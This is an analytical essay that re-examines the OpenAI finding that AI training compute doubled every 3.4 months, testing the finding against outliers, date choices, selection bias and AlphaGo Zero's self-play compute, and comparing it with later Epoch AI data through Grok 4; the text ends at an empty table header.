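The line rises by 1.10 orders of magnitude a year, which means compute doubles every 3.3 months. This is close enough to OpenAI's result that the 12 points can fairly substitute for the 15. Epoch AI's table also has values for two of the missing systems, GoogleNet and the Dota 2 bot, and adding them gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. AlphaZero, the third missing system, is excluded because Epoch AI's and OpenAI's compute estimates for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related system, differ widely.

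For these 12 points, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 5.4 months, but this assumes the systems are a random sample, which they aren't.

AlexNet used 13 times as much compute as the fitted line gives for its date. Fitting the line to only the other 11 systems lowers its value for September 2012 to 15 PF, about 1/32 of what AlexNet used.

The farther a system's date is from the average date of the points, here March 2015, the more the system can change the slope of the fitted line. AlexNet is one of the earliest systems and lies above the line, so it raises the start of the line and makes the climb to 2017 less steep. An early system below the line would make growth look faster. Systems near the average date have little effect on the slope. For example, OpenAI's arithmetic error for Seq2Seq changes the doubling time by less than 0.01 months.

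The size of the tilt depends on AlexNet's distance from the average date, 2.45 years, divided by the sum of the squared distances of all 12 points, 32.9. Raising AlexNet's compute tenfold therefore changes the slope by

−2.45 ÷ 32.9 ≈ −0.07 orders of magnitude a year,

which lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 to 3.5 months. In the two-point calculation the same change would lengthen it from 3.35 to 4.1. With AlphaGo Zero's value held fixed, a threefold error in AlexNet's figure moves the fitted doubling time only to between 3.2 and 3.4 months, and the thirtyfold figure for the winning entry gives 3.7.

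Leaving systems out has a larger effect:

| Systems fitted | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.3 |
| Without AlexNet | 3.0 |
| Without the dropout network | 2.9 |
| Without DQN | 3.7 |
| Without AlexNet and DQN | 3.4 |
| Without AlexNet and the dropout network | 2.4 |

*(Own calculations. Dating the dropout paper to July 2012 instead of June gives 2.9 months without AlexNet and 3.6 without DQN.)*

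AlexNet did not inflate OpenAI's growth rate and, if anything, lowered it. The dropout network from the same laboratory also lowered the rate, and had slightly more influence because it is slightly earlier. DQN raised the rate because it used only about 1/350 of the compute that the fitted line gives for its date. The effects of AlexNet and DQN nearly cancel, so removing both still gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. This cancellation is luck, so the close match between the two-point calculation and the fitted line is weak evidence that either is reliable.

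The other systems from 2013 to 2016 affect the result much less. Removing any one of them leaves the doubling time between 3.2 and 3.4 months. The compute estimate for Neural Machine Translation is very uncertain, but moving it to either end of OpenAI's range also keeps the doubling time between 3.2 and 3.4 months.

### Starting in 2010, 2012 or 2013

Dropping both 2012 systems starts the chart in late 2013 and shortens the doubling time to 2.4 months. Of the first two systems in the new series, one is near the old trend line and the other, DQN, is far below it. DQN is now close to the left end of the chart, so it has more leverage on the slope than before. Dropping DQN too gives a doubling time of 2.9 months for the remaining nine systems.

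In a chart of compute-heavy systems, starting in 2012 makes growth look noticeably faster than starting in 2010 would. The three largest training runs that Epoch AI lists for 2010 and 2011 are the recurrent language model from Johns Hopkins, the Toronto autoencoders and IDSIA's committee of networks for handwritten digits, all of which used a lot of compute for their time. Adding them to the 12 systems raises the doubling time from 3.3 to 4.2 months. The trend line for the original 12, extended back to September 2010, gives 0.23 PF, but the Johns Hopkins model used 54 PF, more than 200 times as much (own calculations).

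OpenAI started its series in 2012 because of the spread of GPU training, which could also explain the growth. A series that starts when a new technology arrives measures how quickly people adopted it, and the growth rate before or after that period may differ.

In the broader sample of Sevilla and colleagues, the same shift of two years makes almost no difference:

| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
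|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 |
| AlexNet to AlphaZero (September 2012 to December 2017) | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| AlexNet to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |

Adding seven models to the 91 others can't change the slope of the fitted line much. The seven also differ from the three runs added above because the broad sample includes small experiments as well as large ones. Several models from 2010 used less than 1/300 of AlexNet's compute, and these low points at the left end of the line offset the high ones.

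Moving the end date has a much larger effect. Starting from AlexNet's month, the doubling time is 3.7 months if the period ends in December 2017 and 5.7 months if it ends in February 2022. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the longer period alone is enough to explain why they found slower growth than OpenAI. Their 3.7-month estimate uses twice as many models as OpenAI's, so it is also fairly good evidence that OpenAI measured growth correctly for the period it studied.

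AlexNet is above the line in this fit too. The line for AlexNet to AlphaZero starts at around 10^16 FLOP, about 1/50 of AlexNet's compute. But one high point has less influence on a fit to 31 models than on a fit to 12.

The intervals partly reflect both the uncertainty in AlexNet's compute estimate and the effect of including AlexNet at all. Sevilla and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means they repeated the fit on 1,000 random samples drawn from the same models. Each time, they multiplied every model's compute by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for estimation errors. Because a sample can repeat some models and omit others, AlexNet would be missing from about 36% of the samples for the AlexNet-to-AlphaZero period (own calculation). The resulting interval for the doubling time, 2.8 to 6.2 months, contains both OpenAI's 3.4 months and the longer period's 5.7 months,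 so five years of data are too few to distinguish the two rates with any confidence.

Epoch AI later ran a similar test on the largest models of recent years, varying the start of its data between 2017 and 2019, and got very similar results. The biggest change was in the growth of chip speed, which was a factor of 1.6 a year when the data started in 2017 and 1.4 when it started in 2018. A start date is safer when many models surround it and no major change of method happened that year, and neither was true of 2012.

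### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for why growth looks fast up to 2017 and slower over the whole decade. Compute may have followed a single trend that slowed, from doubling about every four months to about every five, or a separate group of very large models may have split off in late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, while ordinary models continued on their earlier trend. They favour the second explanation, under which OpenAI fitted a single line through two groups of models.

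| Period | Regular-scale models: doubling time (months) | Large-scale models: doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to AlphaZero (December 2017) | 4.5 (24 models) | 3.0 (7 models, from September 2015) |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.2 (47 models) | 8.7 (15 models) |
| Whole period | 5.7 (72 models) | 10.7 (19 models) |

If the second reading is right, growth measured from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts on the lower line and ends on the upper one, so the 300,000-fold increase includes a one-time jump between the lines. Sevilla and colleagues describe this gap as 10- to 100-fold in their abstract but as two to three orders of magnitude (100- to 1,000-fold) in their conclusion. Dividing the increase by 10 leaves a doubling every 4.1 months, dividing by 100 leaves one every 5.3 months, and dividing by 1,000 leaves one every 7.4 months (own calculations). In each case, the compute figures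 for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would be correct, but the growth rate between them wouldn't describe either group.

They give two reasons for preferring this reading. It better fits what happened next, since Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend did not continue after 2017. It also has a plausible cause, a sharp increase in what some companies were willing to spend. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's belief in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions, though the cost of a run depends on whether it is based on renting the chips or buying them.

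The division between the groups is the weak point. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the unusually large models by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection, of 0.76 standard deviations above the average logarithm of compute for models of about the same date. They list 13 models that could reasonably go in either group. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 and 0.54 changed the doubling time for large-scale models from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6, so the growth rates don't depend much on the exact threshold. But this doesn't show that two groups exist, because any set of models can be split into those with more compute and those with less. The funding argument is better evidence because it doesn't use the compute figures, but Sevilla and colleagues admit that without inside knowledge they can't tell whether these projects were a new category or the continuation of a trend.

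Their own regressions also contain a result that neither reading explains. For all models together, the doubling time is 3.7 months before AlphaZero and 4.5 months after, yet 5.7 months for the whole period. If growth had merely slowed, the doubling time for the whole period would be between 3.7 and 4.5 months. It is longer than both only because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19, a drop by a factor of 20. The same pattern remains when the large-scale models are excluded, with a drop by a factor of about 5 (own calculations).

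The twentyfold fall in compute within a month is an artifact, probably of having too few models in each short period to fix its slope and of a change in the mix of models in the dataset around the break. For all models and for regular-scale ones, the 95% intervals for the doubling time in both periods include 5.7 months, so these data are compatible with a steady doubling every 5.7 months from AlexNet onwards.

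### Using only the largest runs

Fitting only record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier one, may not avoid these problems. Sevilla and colleagues tried such a fit but advise against relying on it, because outliers tend to dominate it and because it reflects expensive efforts to advance the state of the art more than the general trend.

The method discards most of the data because it counts only models that set a record. Only seven models in the dataset did so from 2009 to 2016, and they gave a doubling time of 7.2 months, with an interval from 3.1 to 11.9 months. One very large run also excludes all later models until one exceeds it, so a single overestimate can remove several good data points.

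A list of record-setting models can change with one uncertain estimate. In Epoch AI's current table, AlexNet doesn't set a record because Google's slightly earlier feature learner has a higher training compute estimate. That estimate is very uncertain, and if it were a quarter lower, AlexNet would hold the record for September 2012.

Epoch AI now prefers a rule that depends less on individual runs. Its 2024 update defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. AlexNet qualifies under this rule whether or not the Google run was larger. For 2010 to May 2024, the top-ten rule gives growth of 5.3 times a year, and any cut-off from the top five to the top 20 gives between 5.15 and 5.44. The older rule, based on standard deviations, gives 3.7 times a year for the same database and dates. The doubling time is 5.0 months under the new rule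 and 6.4 months under the old one (own calculation). Choosing between these two reasonable definitions of a large model changes the measured growth rate more than a threefold error in AlexNet's compute would.

### Selection by fame

All these datasets include only models that somebody thought were worth recording. AlexNet and every other system on OpenAI's chart are there because they became famous. Starting from a different model or year does not remove this selection effect.

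Like uncounted research compute, the selection of models distorts a measured growth rate only if the selection changes over time. For example, Sevilla and colleagues note that adding more little-cited papers evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope.

Between 2012 and 2017, however, the compute of the largest training run grew faster than the median. In Epoch AI's table, the median rose from 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP across eight runs in 2012 to 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP across 20 runs in 2017, while the largest run grew from 6.0 × 10^17 to 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

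| | 2012 (FLOP) | 2017 (FLOP) | Increase | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median run | 2.9 × 10^17 | 5.4 × 10^18 | 19-fold | 14 |
| Largest run | 6.0 × 10^17 | 8.4 × 10^20 | 1,400-fold | 5.7 |

*(Own calculations, treating the two years as 60 months apart.)*

These samples are small, and three of the eight runs from 2012 come from a single paper, but the difference is large and comes from the same table over the same five years. In 2012 a compute-heavy run used about twice the median compute, so choosing a large model over a typical one made little difference. By 2017 the largest run used more than 150 times the median. Selecting runs that used "a lot of compute" therefore raises the later end of the chart far more than the earlier end.

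Garfinkel noted that OpenAI's data describe only the best-resourced projects. Those are the right projects to measure when forecasting what the richest laboratory can do. But he argued that the trend implies relatively little if progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) similarly warns that its own trends, drawn from selected frontier models, may not hold for AI in general.

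AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero also come from different fields. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 6.0 months for vision models from 2009 to 2022 and 4.8 months for language models. They found no consistent trend for game-playing systems. Between AlexNet and Xception, another image classifier on OpenAI's chart, training compute doubled every 4.9 months (own calculation).

Broader datasets still favor large training runs, though less strongly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's notable models to forecast how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds. They warn that the notability criteria exclude some models, especially those several orders of magnitude below the frontier, so their median forecasts are probably too low. They also left out data for 2024 because Epoch AI adds some models only months after their release. Both gaps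 directly affect a count of models, but they affect a growth rate only if the share of missing models differs between early and late years.

Starting at AlexNet probably makes measured growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI now counts a model as notable if it meets any of several criteria, including a paper with over 5,000 citations, state-of-the-art performance, or a training cost of more than $1 million and at least 1% of the most expensive run to date. The citation rule favors older papers, since one from 2012 has had 14 years to collect citations and one from 2024 has had two. Many recent models can qualify by cost, but hardly any from the time of AlexNet could have, and AlexNet itself trained on two consumer graphics cards. Early models therefore tend to enter the dataset because they were influential, while recent ones can enter just because they used a lot of compute.

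Uneven coverage has the opposite effect. Epoch AI considers its database most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for 2010 to 2018 and sparse before that. The database is therefore more likely to include small models from recent years than small models from AlexNet's time, which lowers the recent end of the trend line and makes growth look slower. Epoch AI also prefers the largest version when a model comes in several sizes, which matters more for recent families of language models than for AlexNet, which existed mainly in one size.

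Sevilla and colleagues expected the preference for large, recent models to lengthen their doubling times, because the training compute of the largest models in their data had grown more slowly than that of the rest since 2016. In the five years after AlexNet, the same preference shortens the doubling time. The direction of the bias depends on whether compute grew faster or slower in the leading projects than in the rest of the field.

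## How much of the 3.4-month figure comes from AlphaGo Zero?

AlphaGo Zero has a modest effect on the 3.4-month doubling time and a very large one on the 300,000-fold increase. Without it, the twelve-point fit gives a doubling time of 3.7 months instead of 3.3. Its training compute is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP if one counts the games it played against itself to produce its training data and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP if one doesn't, a factor of nearly 500. AlexNet's training compute, by comparison, is uncertain by about 15%.

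### Where the training data came from

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled before training began. The standard count excludes that work because people did it rather than computers.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with only the rules of Go. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move in a self-play game, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a promising line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network then evaluates that position once. The program chose its move based on how often the simulations had tried each one.

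DeepMind trained the network on the finished games so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its estimate of the winner came closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided the search in the next games.

### Counting the operations

The larger of DeepMind's two versions trained for about 40 days. Its network has 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers of 256 filters, and works on a 19 × 19 board. One such layer takes

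19 × 19 × 256 × (3 × 3 × 256) ≈ 213 million multiply-adds.

The 80 layers, plus a few small ones at either end, require 17 billion multiply-adds per position, or 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. That is 24 times what AlexNet needs per image. The calculations in this section are our own, based on the published design and training details.

DeepMind updated the weights 3.1 million times, with 2,048 positions in each batch. With the usual factor of three for the forward and backward passes, this took

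3.1 × 10^6 × 2,048 × 3 × 3.41 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

The program also played 29 million games. If a game lasted 200 moves on average, self-play took

29 × 10^6 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.41 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Self-play takes so much more compute than training because each position took 1,600 evaluations to produce. Training then used each position only about 1.1 times on average, and each use took as much compute as three evaluations.

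This estimate depends mainly on the assumed average length of a game. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) uses 211 moves, which would raise the total to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The program resigned games that it was clearly losing, except in a random 10% of them, so the true average may be lower. At 150 moves, self-play would still have taken 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

DeepMind also tested the network after every 1,000 updates by having it play 400 games against the best earlier version. Over the whole run, these tests added about 1.2 million games and took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 20 times as much computation as the weight updates.

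The hardware fits these numbers. DeepMind ran the weight updates on 64 GPUs, which would each have averaged about 2.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s over 40 days, a reasonable speed for 2017. At that speed, the 64 GPUs would have needed more than 50 years for the self-play. DeepMind ran the self-play games on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but didn't report how many it used. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* calculates that self-play for the smaller version, which trained for three days, must have occupied about 1,600 machines with four TPUs each. The calculation uses the number of games and the 0.4 seconds per move.

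That smaller version had half as many blocks and played 4.9 million games against itself, which took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. It won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

OpenAI evidently counted self-play for the 40-day version. Carey gives the value from OpenAI's analysis as 1,860 pfs-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the rounded 300,000-fold ratio implies. That FLOP figure is half the total calculated above. OpenAI may have assumed shorter games, estimated from hardware time, or counted a multiply-add as one operation. The gap is within OpenAI's stated margin of error, a factor of 2 to 3.

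DQN, the Atari program on the same chart, also produced its own data by playing. OpenAI counted only its weight updates, but leaving out the play hardly affects the total, because DQN needed one forward pass to choose a move, while each update took as much compute as 96 forward passes (32 examples at three each). Self-play makes up most of AlphaGo Zero's total because of the search, and no other system for which OpenAI published a calculation has a comparable search at every step.

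### The new value in Epoch AI's table

In their 2022 dataset, Sevilla and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero's training compute near 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, which maintains the successor to that dataset, now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

The change probably came after October 2024. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, named AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a closely related program, as the first two models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), last updated on 22 October, still counted two models from 2017 above that level. The page's text may have lagged behind the data, so the date isn't certain. The current table includes models up to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which covers the database's documentation, has entries for May and July 2025 but doesn't mention AlphaGo Zero or explain the new value.

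The new value matches the compute for the weight updates alone to two digits, so Epoch AI most likely stopped counting self-play. Its estimation rules make this plausible. When Epoch AI counts operations, it uses a standard formula that has no term for producing the training examples, and its guide has no separate rule for self-play. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* similarly told contributors to calculate compute from GPU-hours or "backpropagation gradient updates". However, that rule was already in place in early 2024, when the database still had the higher value, so it can't by itself explain when the value changed.

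Epoch AI's entry for KataGo, another Go program, probably leaves out most of the self-play too. The entry lists 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, but *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports training KataGo for a week on "several dozen GPUs". Spread over a week on 36 GPUs, the listed figure is only about 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, less than the peak speed of the GTX 580s that trained AlexNet (own calculation).

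The revision lowered the estimate for AlphaGo Master to 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The table's first model above 10^23 FLOP is now DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, from October 2019, two years later than before. AlphaGo Zero now ranks below the program that beat Lee Sedol, which is listed at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

### The growth rate under each count

| Value for AlphaGo Zero | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Doubling time from AlexNet (months) | Twelve-point fit (months) |
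|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 6.5 × 10^20 | 1,400 | 5.8 | 3.95 |
| Implied by OpenAI's 300,000-fold ratio | 1.4 × 10^23 | 300,000 | 3.35 | 3.3 |
| Weight updates and self-play | 3.2 × 10^23 | 670,000 | 3.15 | 3.2 |

*(Own calculations, with self-play at 200 moves a game.)*

In the two-point comparison, leaving out self-play lengthens the doubling time from 3.35 to 5.8 months. The fitted line changes much less, with growth falling from about 12-fold a year to about 8-fold.

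Training compute for the other systems on OpenAI's chart was already growing quickly by 2016. Google's Neural Machine Translation system came out 48 months after AlexNet and took 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14,000 times AlexNet's total, or a doubling every 3.5 months (own calculation). The growth rate is therefore close to OpenAI's even without AlphaGo Zero.

But the translation system's figure is weak evidence, because it depends on OpenAI's guess that the production model needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as a shorter run. The factors in OpenAI's formula multiply to 6.6 × 10^21, so Epoch AI's value probably comes from the same guess. A factor of 10 would give a doubling time of 4.0 months from AlexNet, and a factor of 100 would give 3.1 months (own calculations).

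Removing the largest systems from the twelve-point fit one after another shows how much the result depends on them:

| Systems removed | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero and Neural Machine Translation | 4.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Neural Machine Translation and Neural Architecture Search | 4.7 |

*(Own calculations.)*

Removing the highest late points always makes growth look slower, so 4.7 months isn't a better estimate than 3.3. But the totals for the three removed systems depend on unusual choices: counting self-play, guessing the translation system's scaling factor, and counting every trial network in Neural Architecture Search. The other nine systems have more conventional totals, and their compute still doubled in under five months.

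The revised value also affects doubling times based only on the largest run of each year, such as the 5.7 months between 2012 and 2017 in Epoch AI's current table. If AlphaGo Zero instead used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, it would be by far the largest run of 2017, and that doubling time would fall to 3.2 months (own calculation). Differences between the current table and OpenAI's trend therefore partly reflect different ways of counting compute.

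Sevilla and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master were outliers even among record-setting models. For 2016 to 2022, their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two programs and 7.5 months without them, although their text describes the first figure as about a year. Leaving the two out raises the share of variation explained by the fitted line from 66% to 93%. Both programs came early in that period, so their high compute made later growth look slower, whereas AlphaGo Zero came at the end of OpenAI's data and made growth look faster.

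### Should self-play count?

The simplest argument for counting self-play is that the computers performed it during the training run. Self-play made up more than 99% of the operations in the total above, and most of the cost. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that renting the TPUs for the 40-day version would have cost about $35 million, and treats the cost of the GPUs that updated the weights as small by comparison. Carey thinks Google's internal costs were about a tenth of its rental prices, which would put the final run at around $3 million. On either estimate, a count of weight updates is a very poor measure of how much hardware a competitor would have needed.

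The result also depended on the search. After training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network could keep improving because it learned from the search, which usually found better moves than the network did alone. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between people. It predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

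Counting only weight updates can miss changes in total compute. If DeepMind had doubled the number of simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero would have used nearly twice as much compute, but the count would have stayed the same. Researchers trying to make such programs more efficient measure the self-play compute that this count omits. Wu, for instance, reports a roughly fivefold reduction in "self-play computation" compared with Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

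The argument against is that including self-play makes AlphaGo Zero hard to compare with AlexNet. ImageNet's photographs and labels took a great deal of human effort, which counts as zero FLOP, while AlphaGo Zero's total includes the production of its data. The update count measures the same activity at both ends, learning from examples that already exist. AlphaGo Zero processed 59 times as many examples as AlexNet, and each took 24 times as much arithmetic:

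59 × 24 ≈ 1,400

The rest of OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase, a factor of more than 200, comes from a change in what the computers were doing (own calculation).

Analysts also don't usually include the compute used to make data in a language model's training compute. Denain and Wu, for example, count synthetic data as research spending. But synthetic text is only partly comparable to AlphaGo Zero's games. A company can generate the text once, with a finished model, and reuse it for later models, whereas AlphaGo Zero's games came from the same network that was learning from them, and the 40-day run could not have continued without new games.

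OpenAI was therefore right to include self-play if training compute means all the operations in a training run. But the 300,000-fold increase then arises both because networks learned from more examples, with more arithmetic for each, and because computers took over producing the examples. The 1,400-fold figure is a better measure of the growth in compute used for learning alone.

### Did growth stop after AlphaGo Zero?

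The choice also affects the best-known evidence that OpenAI's trend ended soon after its publication. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov measured the slowdown from AlphaGo Zero. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. To stay on the trend, a training run would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute by April 2021, which Lyzhov expected to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

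A reader objected that an earlier estimate for AlphaStar, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov replied that this estimate had counted all 600 agents in DeepMind's training league as training for the full 14 days, though they had trained one after another. From DeepMind's later paper, Lyzhov calculated 2.0 × 10^23. Rahman, who later worked on Epoch AI's list of large models, corrected this to 6 × 10^22 because Lyzhov had confused single TPU chips with boards that hold several. Epoch AI's current value is 1.1 × 10^23. All three later estimates are below GPT-3's total, so the correction doesn't weaken Lyzhov's conclusion.

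Changing AlphaGo Zero's value does. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 480 times AlphaGo Zero's weight updates:

| Starting point | Increase to GPT-3 | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with self-play, as Lyzhov counted it | 1.5-fold | 54 |
| AlphaGo Zero, weight updates only | 480-fold | 3.5 |
| Neural Machine Translation | 47-fold | 7.9 |

*(Doubling times and the last two increases are own calculations.)*

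If we count only AlphaGo Zero's updates and leave out self-play, it was not the largest run of its time. The translation system had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. Measured from that system, compute doubled every 7.9 months until GPT-3, so it still grew substantially, but much more slowly than OpenAI's trend. Growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 happens to match that trend almost exactly when we count only updates, but this comparison starts too low.

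The twelve-point line gives a similar result. Extended to April 2021, it predicts a training run with about 260 times GPT-3's compute if AlphaGo Zero is plotted at OpenAI's value, and about 13 times if only AlphaGo Zero's weight updates are counted (own calculations). GPT-3 was still the largest training run in Epoch AI's table that month, so growth had fallen behind the trend under either count.

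## What growth do later datasets find from AlexNet to the present?

In later datasets, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since AlexNet, doubling every five to six months. Epoch AI's largest published estimate is for Grok 4, a language model from July 2025, which used about a billion times as much training compute as AlexNet. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, a training run at that date would have used about 35,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

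### From 15 systems to thousands

OpenAI fitted its trend to 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues had 123 in 2022, and Epoch AI has since expanded their dataset. According to Epoch AI's documentation, it held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Most of them are recent. The dataset has 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, compared with 131 language models and 152 vision models from between 2010 and 2018, the period that includes AlexNet.

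Few of these records are used in trend lines. For its page on notable models since 2010, Epoch AI started with a database of just over 2,700 models and kept the 428 that were notable and had both a publication date and a compute estimate.

Besides the tests for citations, cost and state-of-the-art results, a model can qualify as notable by having over a million monthly users or by its historical significance, and staff can add others at their discretion. A state-of-the-art result normally has to be on a recognised benchmark, meaning one with at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. AlexNet would qualify on its ImageNet result alone. The documentation sets the citation threshold at 5,000, but the Epoch AI page that introduces the database still gives 1,000, the threshold used in the 2024 analysis.

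Other charts reuse Epoch AI's records. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* converts them to petaFLOP, so AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP becomes 470 petaFLOP, the same figure as in OpenAI's appendix. Dror Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots only the highest value reached so far. AlexNet doesn't affect such a line because Google's earlier feature learner has a higher value. These charts don't independently confirm AlexNet's figure, and an error in Epoch AI's record would appear in all of them.

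### Growth rates from different samples

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 |
| Notable models, headline of the current page | Since 2010 | 4.4 times | – | 5.6 |
| Notable models, regression on the same page | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7 times | 4.3–5.2 | 5.4 |
| Ten largest models at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 |
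| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 | 3.7 |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 4–6 | 5.2 |

*(All growth rates are Epoch AI's. Doubling times are own calculations, except the last.)*

Epoch AI doesn't explain why its current page gives two rates for the same models. The headline rate may be left over from an earlier fit. Both rates lie within the regression's interval, but over the 12.8 years from AlexNet to Grok 4, growth of 4.7 times a year gives a total 2.3 times as large as growth of 4.4 times a year (own calculation).

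The rise from 4.1 to 4.7 isn't good evidence that growth sped up after May 2024. The two intervals overlap, and Epoch AI changed its data and its notability rules in the meantime. Epoch AI tested for an acceleration among notable models in 2024 and found no robust sign of one, but couldn't rule it out. In the newer fit, publication date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The table's 2025 models alone range from a Google DeepMind weather model at 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP to Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26, a factor of about 52,000.

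Training compute has grown faster for the largest models than for notable models overall, mostly because of the years right after AlexNet. Using data only up to mid-2020, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 6.9 times a year for the ten largest models and 3.2 times a year for all notable ones. Epoch AI suggests that until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly on modest GPU clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, though it fits the fact that AlexNet used little of the available hardware.

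The slowdown also depends on which models are included. Growth after 2018 is 4.2 times a year without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and 3.3 times with them. That analysis predates the table's current, much lower value for AlphaGo Zero.

Training compute has grown fastest for language models because they started far below the largest models of any kind. The original Transformer, from June 2017, took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Less than three years later, GPT-3 took 42,000 times as much, a doubling every 2.3 months (own calculation). Once language models had caught up with the largest models, around mid-2020, compute growth for the ten largest language models slowed to about 5 times a year.

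The choice of starting date exaggerates this catch-up. Epoch AI began the series in June 2017 because it had little earlier data, so the series omits Google's Neural Machine Translation system of September 2016. That system, also a language model, took about 890 times as much compute as the Transformer (own calculation). Growth up to GPT-3 would be much slower if the series started there.

Splitting the data by company changes the estimated growth rate less. Training compute for the largest models grew by a factor of about 5 a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7 a year at Meta, measured from various starting dates to May 2024. These estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

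According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, training compute among the five largest language models has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, that increase takes 5.7 years (own calculation). Of the published rates, 5 times a year best describes the leading language models of recent years, but it doesn't cover AlexNet's period.

### From AlexNet to Grok 4

Epoch AI dates AlexNet to 30 September 2012 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to 9 July 2025. The increase between them is

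5.0 × 10^26 ÷ 4.7 × 10^17 ≈ 1.06 × 10^9,

or 30.0 doublings in 153.3 months. Compute therefore doubled every 5.1 months on average and grew 5.1-fold a year (own calculation).

At one doubling every 3.4 months, the same period would have held 45.1 doublings:

4.7 × 10^17 × 2^45.1 ≈ 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP.

That is 35,000 times Grok 4's total. A line with this slope starting at AlexNet reaches Grok 4's level in March 2021, more than four years too early. Part of the excess comes from starting at AlexNet, which lay well above OpenAI's fitted line. Dividing the prediction by 13, the factor by which AlexNet exceeds the line in the twelve-point fit, still leaves it 2,700 times too high (own calculations).

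No existing hardware could have kept up with the old trend. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If the whole site ran at 40% of its peak, a run of 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP would take more than 900 years, while Grok 4's run would take about ten days (own calculations).

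The average of 5.1 months hides large differences between periods. Four runs that each set a record in Epoch AI's current table divide the 13 years as follows:

| From | To | Months | Increase | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
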